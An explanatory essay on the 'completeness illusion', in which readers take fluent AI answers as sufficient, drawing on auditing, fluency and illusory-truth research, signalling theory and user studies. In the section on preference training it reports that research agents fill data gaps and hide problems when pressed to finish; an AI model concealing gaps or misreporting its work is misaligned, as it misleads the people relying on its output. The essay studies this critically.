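# The completeness illusion: why fluent AI answers seem analytically sufficient

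## What is the completeness illusion, and when is an analysis complete?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write summaries, reports and recommendations that most people find easy to read. The completeness illusion is a reader's or evaluator's judgement that such an answer is sufficient, when that judgement is based on the answer's polish rather than on a check of what the answer should contain. Polish means the surface features of a text: fluent prose, headings, lists, length and a confident tone. Fluency is only how easily the text reads. Neither is evidence that the content is correct or complete. Because the definition depends on the basis for the judgement, a reader who accepts a report because it reads well is under the illusion even if the report happens to be complete.

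Bruce Tognazzini, of the web-design consultancy Nielsen Norman Group, coined "illusion of completeness" in 1998 for web pages whose first screen looked finished, so that visitors never scrolled down. *Scrolling and the illusion of completeness* (Oldfield, 2020) describes a usability study in which 75% of participants did not realise that a company's page continued below the screen. All of those participants clicked the large button and entered their details, only to learn that the company did not serve their area. They could have found the missing information by scrolling down, but a reader of an AI answer has no further text to check.

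Writers on AI have since adopted the phrase, mostly in trade articles and company blogs, and it has no settled scholarly definition. The firm Invivia applies it to the "perceived accuracy or wholeness" of AI-generated content, which conflates two different qualities, and cites bold type and sentences of similar length as examples of what produces the effect. Cluing's *Fluent but not wise*, a company blog post, warns of a sense of completeness that can stop people asking what might be missing. *What you see is all there is*, by thecognitivepsychologist, gives a more concrete example, in which a chatbot that cannot read paywalled newspaper articles still produces a coherent account without listing the sources it failed to reach. These pieces offer observations and arguments, but none measures the effect.

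Researchers have named several related ideas. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) describe an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis but explore only those that suit AI tools. This illusion concerns the questions a whole field asks, while the completeness illusion concerns a single answer. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, and his colleagues use "epistemia" to mean treating plausible language as a substitute for truth, as he explains in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026). In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025) likewise worry about readers who treat fluent guesses as facts. Both are mainly about falsehood, but a text can be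 entirely true and still mislead by what it omits. The closest idea is the "illusion of information adequacy", which Gehlbach, Robinson and colleagues (2024) define as people's general tendency to assume they have enough information to decide.

### The triage memo

In a fictional example, a hospital asks a model for a memo on whether its emergency department should adopt a triage tool, which is software that sorts arriving patients by urgency. The board will base its decision on the memo. An adequate answer must include ten facts, considerations or caveats, called required points here. The model's memo includes seven of them and recommends adoption.

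| | Required point | In the memo? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the tool does: it gives each patient one of five urgency levels | Yes |
| 2 | How often its level matched that of senior clinicians in a study | Yes |
| 3 | How waiting times changed in a pilot | Yes |
| 4 | What it costs to buy and run | Yes |
| 5 | How it connects to the hospital's patient records | Yes |
| 6 | What training the nurses would need | Yes |
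| 7 | Whether it has regulatory approval and meets data-protection law | Yes |
| 8 | How often it rates a seriously ill patient as non-urgent | No |
| 9 | Whether the study's patients resemble the hospital's own (it enrolled no children, who are a quarter of arrivals here) | No |
| 10 | What staff should do when the tool goes offline | No |

Say that the memo consists of thirty factual statements, all of them true and well written. Two fractions then describe it:

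- Accuracy = true statements in the answer ÷ all statements in the answer = 30/30 = 100%
- Coverage = required points in the answer ÷ all required points = 7/10 = 70%

A board member can check the memo's accuracy by looking up each of its thirty statements. To check coverage, she needs to know that there are ten points to cover, and that number is not in the memo. If the model adds ten true sentences about licence fees, accuracy is 40/40 but coverage is still 7/10. Yet point 9 alone could reverse the recommendation, because the tool would be used to sort children and nobody in the study had tested it on a child.

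Coverage calculated this way gives staff training the same weight as the risk of missing a heart attack. It also relies on a given list of ten items. How to weight the items and where to get the list are measurement problems.

### False, incomplete, overcertain

An adequate memo might cover points 2 and 8 in one sentence: "In a study at two hospitals, the tool's urgency level matched that of senior clinicians for 88% of patients, but it rated 3% of the seriously ill as non-urgent." Three small changes would each damage this sentence in a different way.

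If the sentence said 98% instead of 88%, it would be false. This would be a commission error, which is anything in an answer that is false or unsupported. A reader could find the error by checking the study.

If we restore the figure and delete everything after "patients", the remaining sentence is true, and it is the one the model wrote. This is an omission, which means the answer leaves out a required point, in this case the 3%.

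The last change restores the sentence but cuts its opening phrase, "in a study at two hospitals": "The tool's urgency level matches that of senior clinicians for 88% of patients, but it rates 3% of the seriously ill as non-urgent." Both figures are still there, but the sentence is overcertain because it presents a finding from two hospitals as true of the tool everywhere. The missing phrase was a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens a claim, and without it the reader no longer sees a doubt that is plain in the source. AI summaries of research often overgeneralise in this way. Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries 'exaggerate findings', study warns* quotes Uwe Peters, a philosopher at Utrecht University and co-author of the study, who found that such overgeneralisations occurred "frequently and systematically". The study warns that they could lead practitioners to unsafe interventions.

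Omission and overcertainty can overlap, because a lost caveat is also something missing. A workable test is whether the claim still on the page is stronger than the evidence allows. If it is, the sentence is overcertain, and the repair is to weaken it. The model's own sentence still ties the 88% to a study at two hospitals, which is as much as the evidence supports, so the fault is an omission and the repair is to add the 3%. One memo can have all three faults.

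### Complete for which question, and for whom?

A text can be judged complete only for a particular use. People who manage databases met this problem long before chatbots. Wang and Strong (1996) observed in *Beyond accuracy* that firms trying to improve their data focused narrowly on accuracy, while the people who used the data had a much broader idea of quality. Under a common definition in that field, data are complete when they have enough breadth, depth and scope for the task at hand.

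*Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014), a doctoral thesis, puts the idea in a formula. Let D^a be the database that an organisation actually has, D^i the ideal database with every relevant fact in it, and Q a question. The available database is complete for Q if

Q(D^a) = Q(D^i),

that is, if it gives the same answer as the ideal one would. A staff register with half its telephone numbers missing is complete for the question "How many nurses work in the emergency department?" and incomplete for "How do we reach them tonight?" The thesis considers only databases that lack facts, never databases with wrong ones, and only questions for which a missing fact cannot create a false answer. Under those conditions every item returned is correct and the answer can still fall short, which is the position of the triage memo.

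The analogy is limited because a database query has one exact answer, whereas two competent doctors might draw up somewhat different lists for the hospital board. But in both cases, completeness depends on the question. One sentence is a complete answer if the finance director asks only what the licence costs in the first year, while twenty pages on prices, software and training are incomplete for a board that must decide whether to adopt the tool. Completeness also depends on the purpose and the reader. A board deciding whether the tool deserves a second meeting needs fewer points than one about to sign a contract. A memo to a head of emergency medicine who ran the study can leave out that it enrolled no children, because she already knows, but the same memo would be incomplete for the board.

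### Why omissions are harder to see than errors

An omission is harder to catch than a false sentence because it gives a sceptical reader no claim, figure or source to check. To notice it, the reader must already know what the answer should include, and people often consult a model because they lack that knowledge.

Auditors have built this difference into their procedures. *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, separates "existence", the claim that recorded assets and transactions are real, from "completeness", the claim that the accounts include everything they should. To test existence, an auditor picks an entry in the ledger and looks for the invoice behind it. This method cannot find a sale that nobody entered, so to test completeness, the auditor has to start outside the ledger, with sales orders or cash register records, and check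 whether each one was entered.

Even professional auditors sometimes test in the easier direction. ACCA, an accountancy body that reviews its members' audits, listed common failings in December 2023. Some auditors had drawn their samples of sales from the ledger itself. Others had checked only that invoice numbers ran in sequence, which ACCA noted shows only that the accounting system can number invoices in order. ACCA advises auditors to consider "what's not there, rather than what is". Under an archived PCAOB interpretation, management's own assurance of completeness is not sufficient evidence. A board member who asks the model "Is this memo complete?" is relying on the same kind of assurance.

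Readers can also mistake an omission for a "no". A missing entry means "no" only when the source is complete, and otherwise it means "unknown". If Dr Lee is missing from a complete staff list, then Dr Lee does not work there, but if the list covers only the day shift, the question stays open. A board that finds nothing about children in the memo may conclude that children pose no difficulty, but that follows only if the memo is complete, which is in doubt. Language models make this mistake too. In *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), researchers gave models pairs of cases, one with a complete source and one with a partial source, and the models did not reliably tell a justified "no" from an "unknown". Explicit rules in the prompt improved the results but did not eliminate the problem.

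*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tests whether models notice missing items as well as they notice wrong ones. The researchers took 240 answer keys, each a list of acceptable answers to a vocabulary task, and either added two wrong entries or removed two right ones. Then they asked models to repair the keys. Two smaller models from the Qwen2.5 family caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A larger one restored 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five additions, on average, to keys that needed none. The wrong entries were in the text the models were given, while the models had to supply the missing ones from their own knowledge. These are older models working on word lists, so the size of the difference may not hold for current systems or for memos, but its direction is consistent with the auditors' experience.

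### How models write, and how people grade them

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, appends it and repeats. The probabilities come from pretraining, in which the model learns the patterns of a very large body of text. According to the OpenAI paper *Why language models hallucinate*, this training would cause errors even if every training text were free of them. The model stops when it selects a stop marker, so where it stops depends on how texts of that kind usually end. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) describes a model fresh from pretraining that was given a problem about an overworked student and, instead of solving it, produced more of the exam paper, including a line promising partial credit.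 Other such models often returned nothing when a coding request ended with the mark that closes a block of code, probably because the text already looked finished. Later training largely removes this behaviour. Many current systems also search the web or run programs before they answer, so Quattrociocchi's claim that a model cannot check its output against the world is too strong. But the model still writes the memo token by token, and it can produce a smooth closing paragraph after seven points as easily as after ten.

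Preference training, part of what turns a pretrained model into an assistant, adjusts the model toward answers that human raters, or a model trained on their choices, prefer. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the developer then adjusts the assistant until its answers score well with that model. A rater who compares the seven-point triage memo with a clumsier ten-point one, and has no list of required points, may not know what the extra three are worth. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that carry out research, argues that such training rewards continuing over stopping, so models fill gaps in the data that they should report. It relies on earlier work for the effect of the training itself. Its own experiment varied the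 prompt. When the prompt no longer pressed models to finish, they hid the problem much less but filled in missing material just as often.

Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers and researchers increasingly use an AI judge, a language model that grades or compares the outputs of language models. The judge receives the request, the answer and some instructions, and returns a score or a verdict. It may also receive source documents or a checklist of required points, which it grades one at a time. Without these, it is in much the same position as the board member. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested judges on clinical notes and measured their AUC, the probability that a judge ranks a randomly chosen flawed text as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The best judge scored 0.811 on texts with a wrong statement and 0.575 on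 texts with an omission. The two scores are not quite comparable, because physicians had labelled the wrong statements, whereas the omissions came from the researchers' own test set, which had no outside check.

Calibration is the match between stated or felt confidence and the actual rate of being right. Suppose a model makes a hundred statements and gives each a 90% chance of being true. It is well calibrated if ninety are true, and overconfident by twenty percentage points if only seventy are. In ordinary prose, hedges such as "may" and "probably" take the place of percentages, but they are unreliable. Columbia Journalism Review reports research from the Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University, in which AI answers could sound certain when wrong and tentative when right. Calibration also applies only to the statements a model makes, not to what it leaves out. Even if the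 triage memo gave the right odds for each of its thirty statements, the board would still not learn that the study enrolled no children.

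## Why does easy reading feel like knowing enough?

A board member who has read the triage memo may believe both that its statements are true and that they are enough to decide on. Psychologists have mostly studied these beliefs separately. Some have tested whether people more readily believe statements that are easy to take in. Others have studied people who receive only part of the relevant information and still feel that they have enough. This second effect does not depend on good writing, so a clumsy memo with three missing points could also produce it.

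### From ease of reading to belief

Psychologists call the felt ease of taking in information "processing fluency". It can come from clear print or having met a claim before, as well as from fluent writing. *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018) explains how ease could pass for truth. People judge a claim by asking, for instance, whether it fits what they already know and whether there is evidence for it. They can answer by working through the details, which takes effort, or by relying on how easy the claim is to process. Whichever of these questions they ask, ease makes them more likely to accept the claim.

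Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested the idea by showing 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read on a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. Although colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true, participants judged the clear statements true more often than chance, while the fainter ones stayed at chance level. The effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations. If the judgements formed two overlapping bell curves, a clear statement would score higher than a faint one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

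Later researchers have had trouble replicating this effect. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies using statements in high-contrast and low-contrast type. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make reading easier, but they were no more inclined to believe them. When the researchers combined their data with the published studies, the effect of contrast looked less robust than people had thought.

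The evidence on repetition is much firmer. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* (2026) describes the first experiment, in which Hasher and colleagues asked people to rate the truth of trivia statements over several sessions. Participants gave higher ratings to statements repeated across sessions than to those that appeared only once, whether or not the statements were true. The usual explanation of this "truth effect" is that repeated statements are easier to process and people take that ease as a sign of truth. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed participants some statements as many as 27 times and found that belief kept rising with the number of repetitions.

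*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) provides the best estimate of the effect's size, pooling 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correction for the over-representation of small studies with striking results, the estimate was 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. Assuming the same bell curves as before, a repeated statement would seem truer than a new one about 60% of the time. Repetition does affect belief, but most of the variation in what people believe comes from other factors.

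It is uncertain how far this carries over to a memo, because the experiments mostly use single sentences whose truth participants are unlikely to know, such as a claim about the population of Greenland. But a long AI answer may also repeat a claim, by stating its recommendation in the opening, arguing for it in the middle and restating it at the end. Ye and colleagues found that restating a claim in different words raised its credibility at least as much as repeating it verbatim, although only 16 of their 366 effect sizes came from reworded statements. A recommendation might therefore gain some credibility just from being repeated.

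A larger gap between this research and the completeness illusion is that participants in the truth-effect experiments were not asked about sufficiency. All thirty statements in the triage memo are true, so a reader is not harmed by believing them too readily. She is misled only if believing them leads her to believe that the memo is sufficient.

### From half the facts to a sense of having enough

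Gehlbach and colleagues recruited 1,261 American adults online and gave them an article about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could stay where it was and hope for rain, or merge with another school. A control group of 252 people read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. A second group of 503 read the neutral fact and only the arguments for merging. The remaining 506 read the neutral fact and only the arguments for staying separate. If the seven items count as the required points, coverage was 100% for the control group and 4/7, or 57%, for the other two groups.

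After making a recommendation, half of the people with partial articles went straight on to questions about their information. They rated it as adequate as the control group rated theirs (estimated difference 0.00, 95% confidence interval −0.021 to 0.022) and felt just as competent to decide. Yet recommendations depended heavily on which article people had read. About 88% of those who had read the case for merging recommended it, compared with 55% of the control group and about 23% of those who had read the case against. People with partial articles also rated their confidence higher, at 71 out of 100 on average against 65 in the control group.

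The other half of the people with partial articles then read a second article containing the arguments they had missed. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that first impressions would stick, but when they pooled the two groups, the share in favour of merging was close to the control group's, and average confidence fell from 71 to 67. Encouragingly, this suggests that people will use the missing half if somebody supplies it. But the two groups still disagreed. Of those who had first read the case for merging, 64% still wanted to merge, while 68% of those who had first read the opposite case still wanted to keep the schools apart. This left the groups about 32 percentage points apart after reading the same arguments, roughly half the original gap.

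The study's adequacy scale measured whether the information was believable, relevant, important and trustworthy as well as whether there was enough of it. This is a weakness because half an article can be as believable as a whole one. Participants also rated more directly whether they understood enough of the key details to decide well, and the average rating was about two-thirds of the way up the scale in every group. They were also fairly curious to read a second article, so feeling ready to decide had not removed their interest in learning more.

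Another objection is that participants had no way of knowing that anything was missing. Gehlbach and colleagues say the same of real situations in general, and it is true of many people who read an AI answer. Even so, a warning might not have been enough, as an older experiment suggests. *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) describes how participants read the background to legal disputes, followed by arguments from one side or from both, and predicted what a jury would decide. The people who read one side knew that the other side had a case, and could have worked out much of it for themselves. Their predictions still leaned towards the side they had read, and they were more confident than the people who had read both. This is probably because arguments for one side make a consistent story, with nothing in it to raise a doubt. The triage memo is consistent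 in the same way, because the three points it omits are all reasons for caution and the other seven fit together well without them.

Consumer researchers study a similar failure called omission neglect, in which people judge a product on the attributes they are shown and do not mark it down for missing ones. Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, point out that a shopper with fewer important facts ought to make a more moderate judgement and hold it less confidently, but the studies they review often found extreme judgements and high confidence. Some shoppers don't notice that attributes are missing, while others assume the missing ones are as good as those shown.

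In their first experiment, Mantel and colleagues showed 39 students a description of a fictitious pen that listed four attributes, including that it wrote smoothly and did not skip. The students said how likely they were to buy it, then rated those four attributes and four that the description had omitted, such as non-smear ink. Students in a neutral mood rated their likelihood of buying at 5.0 out of 7 and the omitted attributes at 5.1. Students whom the researchers had first cheered up with pleasant words gave lower ratings, 3.8 and 4.3. Mantel and colleagues infer that the cheerful students had noticed the omissions and become more cautious.

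This experiment alone is weak evidence for that inference. The sample was tiny, and a student who rates non-smear ink highly may just like it, without assuming the pen has it. A later experiment in the same article compared full descriptions with partial ones, and the good mood made people more cautious only when important information was missing. The article also reviews work on expertise that is more clearly relevant to AI answers. People who know a type of product well are better at noticing what a description lacks, which fits the idea that spotting an omission takes knowing what should be there.

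A reader can also overrate how well she understands what she reads. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 demonstration of this by Rozenblit and Keil, who named it the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. After writing step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, they gave lower ratings. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have since found the illusion in experts as well as novices, so expertise may protect people less against it than against omission neglect.

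One explanation, from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024), is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how its parts produce the result. The question "How does it work?" can mean either. A board member who has read that the triage tool assigns one of five urgency levels knows what the tool is for. She may feel she also knows how it chooses a level, until a colleague asks which measurements it relies on and what happens when one is missing. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that such illusions will grow as search engines and AI make outside knowledge easier to get, because people may count what they can look up as something they know. This forecast rests on less evidence than the basic effect.

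### Is ease such a bad guide?

A reader who trusts what is easy to read may be behaving sensibly. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* argues from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, that ease is a reliable cue to truth as long as most of the statements a person has met are true. A claim usually feels easy because we have come across it, or something like it, before. If most of what we come across is true, most of what feels familiar is too. Repetition is also evidence of truth. For example, an event has one correct date and many possible wrong ones, so a date we hear twice is more likely to be correct. Hassan and Barber add that people learn to treat ease as a marker of truth because the two often go together.

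Readers can also stop relying on ease when they have a reason to. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, the effect of repetition was 0.47 when people had first read the statements passively. It fell to 0.10, not reliably different from zero, when they had judged the truth of each statement on first reading. This protection seems to wear off after about two days. When a statement was first presented with a sign that it was false, the effect reversed to −0.18, meaning people believed repeated statements less than new ones. Qualifiers such as "it is unlikely that" produced a larger reversal of −0.57, but that estimate is based on only seven effect sizes. General warnings that some of the statements might be false made no reliable difference. These subgroup figures are rough because they do not adjust for other differences between the studies.

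Other experiments changed what the feeling of ease meant to participants. In *Is it all about the feeling?*, people who were given another explanation for changes in how they felt showed a smaller truth effect, as though they had discounted the feeling as evidence. Researchers have also trained people to distrust ease by showing them obviously false statements in clear type and obviously true ones in faint type, and telling them after each answer whether they were right. When these people then judged statements they had no knowledge about, they believed the faint ones more. People seem to learn what ease indicates, so they can also learn that it indicates something else.

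Making text harder to read doesn't seem to make people more careful, although it should if easy reading makes them careless. Alter and colleagues had reported that people solved reasoning problems more accurately when the problems appeared in a hard-to-read font, but *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* notes that other researchers found this result difficult to replicate. Meyer and colleagues settled much of the question in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015), which pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on how many problems people solved. Displaying AI answers in a faint font would therefore probably slow readers down without making them think harder.

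These findings weaken any claim that smooth prose overrides a reader's judgement. A narrower worry remains that readers learned what ease and polish indicate from human writing and now judge AI writing the same way.

### What polish used to cost

A report's polish is some evidence of care if a careless author would find it harder to produce than a careful one. Economists call this a costly signal, after the work of Michael Spence in the 1970s. A consultant who spent three weeks on the triage question would usually have the time and skill to write the report up properly, while one who spent an afternoon on it would often hand in something rough. The board could not see the hours of work, so it could use the state of the report to estimate them.

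Suppose that half of all analyses are thorough and half are thin, and that 80% of the thorough ones are polished but only 30% of the thin ones. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a polished analysis is thorough is

P(thorough | polished) = (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 73%.

Polish has raised the board's estimate from 50% to 73%, which is a useful gain from a glance. Now suppose a language model writes the analyses, so that 95% of both the thorough and the thin ones are polished. The table shows the result for 100 of each.

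| | Polished and thorough | Polished and thin | Chance that a polished analysis is thorough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish takes effort | 80 | 30 | 80/110 = 73% |
| Polish is cheap | 95 | 95 | 95/190 = 50% |

In the second case, polish doesn't change the estimate. A board that still trusts a polished analysis at the old rate overestimates its chance of being thorough by 23 percentage points. How much polish should change the estimate depends on the ratio between the rates of polish among thorough and thin analyses, 80 to 30 in the first case and 95 to 95 in the second, not on how common polish is in itself. If models also make thin analyses more numerous, a polished analysis is even less likely to be thorough. With 300 thin analyses for every 100 thorough ones, and 95% of both polished, the chance is only 25%.

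The percentages are invented, and the second case is extreme. A stronger model may write better and also cover more of the required points, which would preserve some link between polish and thoroughness. For example, if 95% of thorough answers and 85% of less thorough ones were polished, polish would raise the estimated chance that an answer is thorough from 50% to 53%.

*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to truth. Articulate prose once took education and editing, so it was a sign of competence, though an imperfect one. With generative AI, it takes almost no effort. The paper calls the result a "Fluency Trap", in which readers go on trusting fluent text as if it still took that effort. It relies on a study of a real market for the claim that the effort has fallen.

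In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and freelancers bid with a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal was tailored to the job. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than another improved a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to favor tailored proposals. Click data showed that freelancers who sent them had put more effort into them, and effort predicted whether they would complete the job successfully.

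After language models spread, the pattern weakened sharply or vanished. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, introduced in April 2023, the more tailored ones had taken less effort. Tailoring no longer predicted whether the hired freelancer would complete the job. Galdin and Silbert also modeled the market as it was before language models and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

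The study supports the signalling argument's main point, that writing can stop being an informative signal when it becomes easy to produce. The parallel with AI analyses is looser, because tailoring involves content as well as finish, and the employers were using it to judge a person, whereas the hospital board is judging a document. Once tailoring stopped predicting good work, the employers were also willing to pay much less for it, which is evidence against the idea that readers go on trusting easily produced polish indefinitely. But an employer on Freelancer.com can compare several proposals for the same job and later sees whether the code gets written. The hospital board has only one memo, and if it adopts the tool, it may take a long time to discover that the missing point about children should have changed its decision.

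## Do people check polished AI text less?

An employer on Freelancer.com can compare bids and wait for the code, but someone who reads a single AI answer often can do neither and must decide how carefully to check it. Studies of AI users give good evidence that people accept wrong answers too readily, and weaker evidence that a polished look is part of the reason. They offer very little evidence on whether people notice that an answer is incomplete.

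### Finished documents in ordinary use

Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, analysed 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026 for its AI Fluency Index. "Fluency" here means a user's skill at working with AI, not how easily a text reads. A Claude model recorded whether each user showed any of 11 behaviours, such as specifying a format or checking a fact.

In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced an "artifact", meaning a finished output such as a document, code or an interactive tool. Users behaved differently in these 1,209 conversations than in the other 8,621.

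| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Provided examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |

People who asked for finished work gave Claude more direction but checked the result less, at least within the chat. Of the three drops in checking, the largest was in the behaviour closest to noticing an omission. Chance is unlikely to explain these drops. If the conversations are independent, the standard error of a difference between two rates is at most about 1.5 percentage points with samples of this size, so even the smallest drop is about two standard errors from zero.

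The drops are also odd because users refined Claude's work more often when Claude produced an artifact, and refinement was associated with more checking. Users who refined the work were four times as likely to identify missing context as users who did not, and 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning.

These findings are correlational. Nobody assigned users to receive either a document or a plain reply, so the two groups were probably doing different kinds of work. Anthropic suggests that people may treat work that looks finished as finished, which would be the completeness illusion or something near it. But it also suggests that artifacts may come from tasks where factual precision matters less than looks or function, such as designing an interface. Users may also check outside the chat, it notes, by running the code, testing the app or showing a draft to a colleague. A programmer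 who runs a script tests it better than one who asks Claude to explain it, yet only the second would count as questioning the reasoning. Users can also silently compare an answer with what they already know.

People who state their goal, specify a format and supply examples at the start may leave less context for Claude to miss, a possibility Anthropic does not list. If so, some of the 5.2-point drop would reflect better instructions rather than less vigilance. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to hold the task constant, such as by giving some users a legal memo as a finished document and others the same memo as chat text.

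The sample contains only conversations with several exchanges, so it excludes anyone who reads one answer and leaves. Those readers are the most likely to have accepted an answer as it stood, although some may have checked it elsewhere.

### An assistant that was secretly wrong

Experimenters can avoid the problem of differing tasks by controlling what each person sees. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

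Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o as often as they liked and were free to ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short, confident rationale. Across three experiments, 1,372 people gave 9,593 responses.

In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, accuracy followed the assistant up and down.

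| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Assistant available and right | 71.0% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the assistant on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They could have caught the errors, because the whole puzzle was on the screen and the arithmetic was easy.

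Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 79.8% figure probably exaggerates it, because the assistant's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of themselves, and participants working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Someone who thought of 10 cents, asked the assistant and saw the same number would count as having surrendered, though the assistant had only confirmed her mistake. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better guide to the harm. Accuracy rose by more than that when the assistant was right, so even an assistant that was wrong about half the time raised average accuracy slightly, to roughly 51%.

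Confidence rose more than accuracy. People with the assistant rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, against 65.3 for those working alone. If we read these ratings as percentages, overconfidence grew from about 20 points (65.3 − 45.8) to about 26 (77.0 − 51). People who had received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. In the third experiment, where people rated their confidence after every puzzle, their ratings were about the same whether the assistant had been right or wrong.

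The second experiment found no reliable evidence that time pressure made people less selective about which of the assistant's answers they adopted. Without a time limit, participants who consulted the assistant adopted 80.3% of its right answers and 74.6% of its wrong ones. With 30 seconds per puzzle, the figures were 67.4% and 72.3%. The time limit lowered accuracy with or without the assistant.

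Money and feedback helped more. In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the assistant's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than just more skeptical of the assistant. Because the experiment introduced payments and feedback together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

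A less encouraging comparison comes from a puzzle that each participant had to solve without the assistant.

| | Alone | Assistant wrong | Cost of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | 11.7 points |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 18.7 points |

People who had a reason to try harder solved more puzzles in both situations, but a wrong assistant reduced their success by at least as much as before. The increase in that reduction from 11.7 to 18.7 could be chance, since the figures for working alone rest on one puzzle per person, but there is no sign that the reduction shrank. A hospital board is unlikely to get feedback on its decision within a year, let alone within seconds.

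People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its errors, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Across all three experiments, when people had consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they accepted its answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and found the right answer 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still gave a wrong answer 7.1% of the time.

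These results are strong evidence that people under-check AI answers, but they don't show how much polish contributes. The assistant was equally confident throughout, and no group received hesitant or clumsy answers, so the experiments don't test Shaw and Nave's claim that people scrutinize fluent, confident output less. People may have followed the assistant because chatbots are usually good at short puzzles, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be sensible. The experiments also can't measure whether people notice missing information, because the answer to each puzzle is a single number.

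### Longer explanations and plainer doubts

An older set of experiments did vary the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 Americans read answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the accuracy figures are dated. The findings about how readers respond to length and wording may hold up longer because they depend less on the model.

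Each participant saw 40 questions, some multiple-choice and some trivia, with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which readers never see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia questions, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true".

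They then measured how well each kind of confidence matched the facts. Expected calibration error sorts the answers into groups by confidence and finds the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share correct|)

Suppose a reader rates 20 answers as 90% likely to be right, and 12 of them are. She rates another 20 as 60% likely to be right, and 10 of them are. Her calibration error is 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.60| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.50| = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

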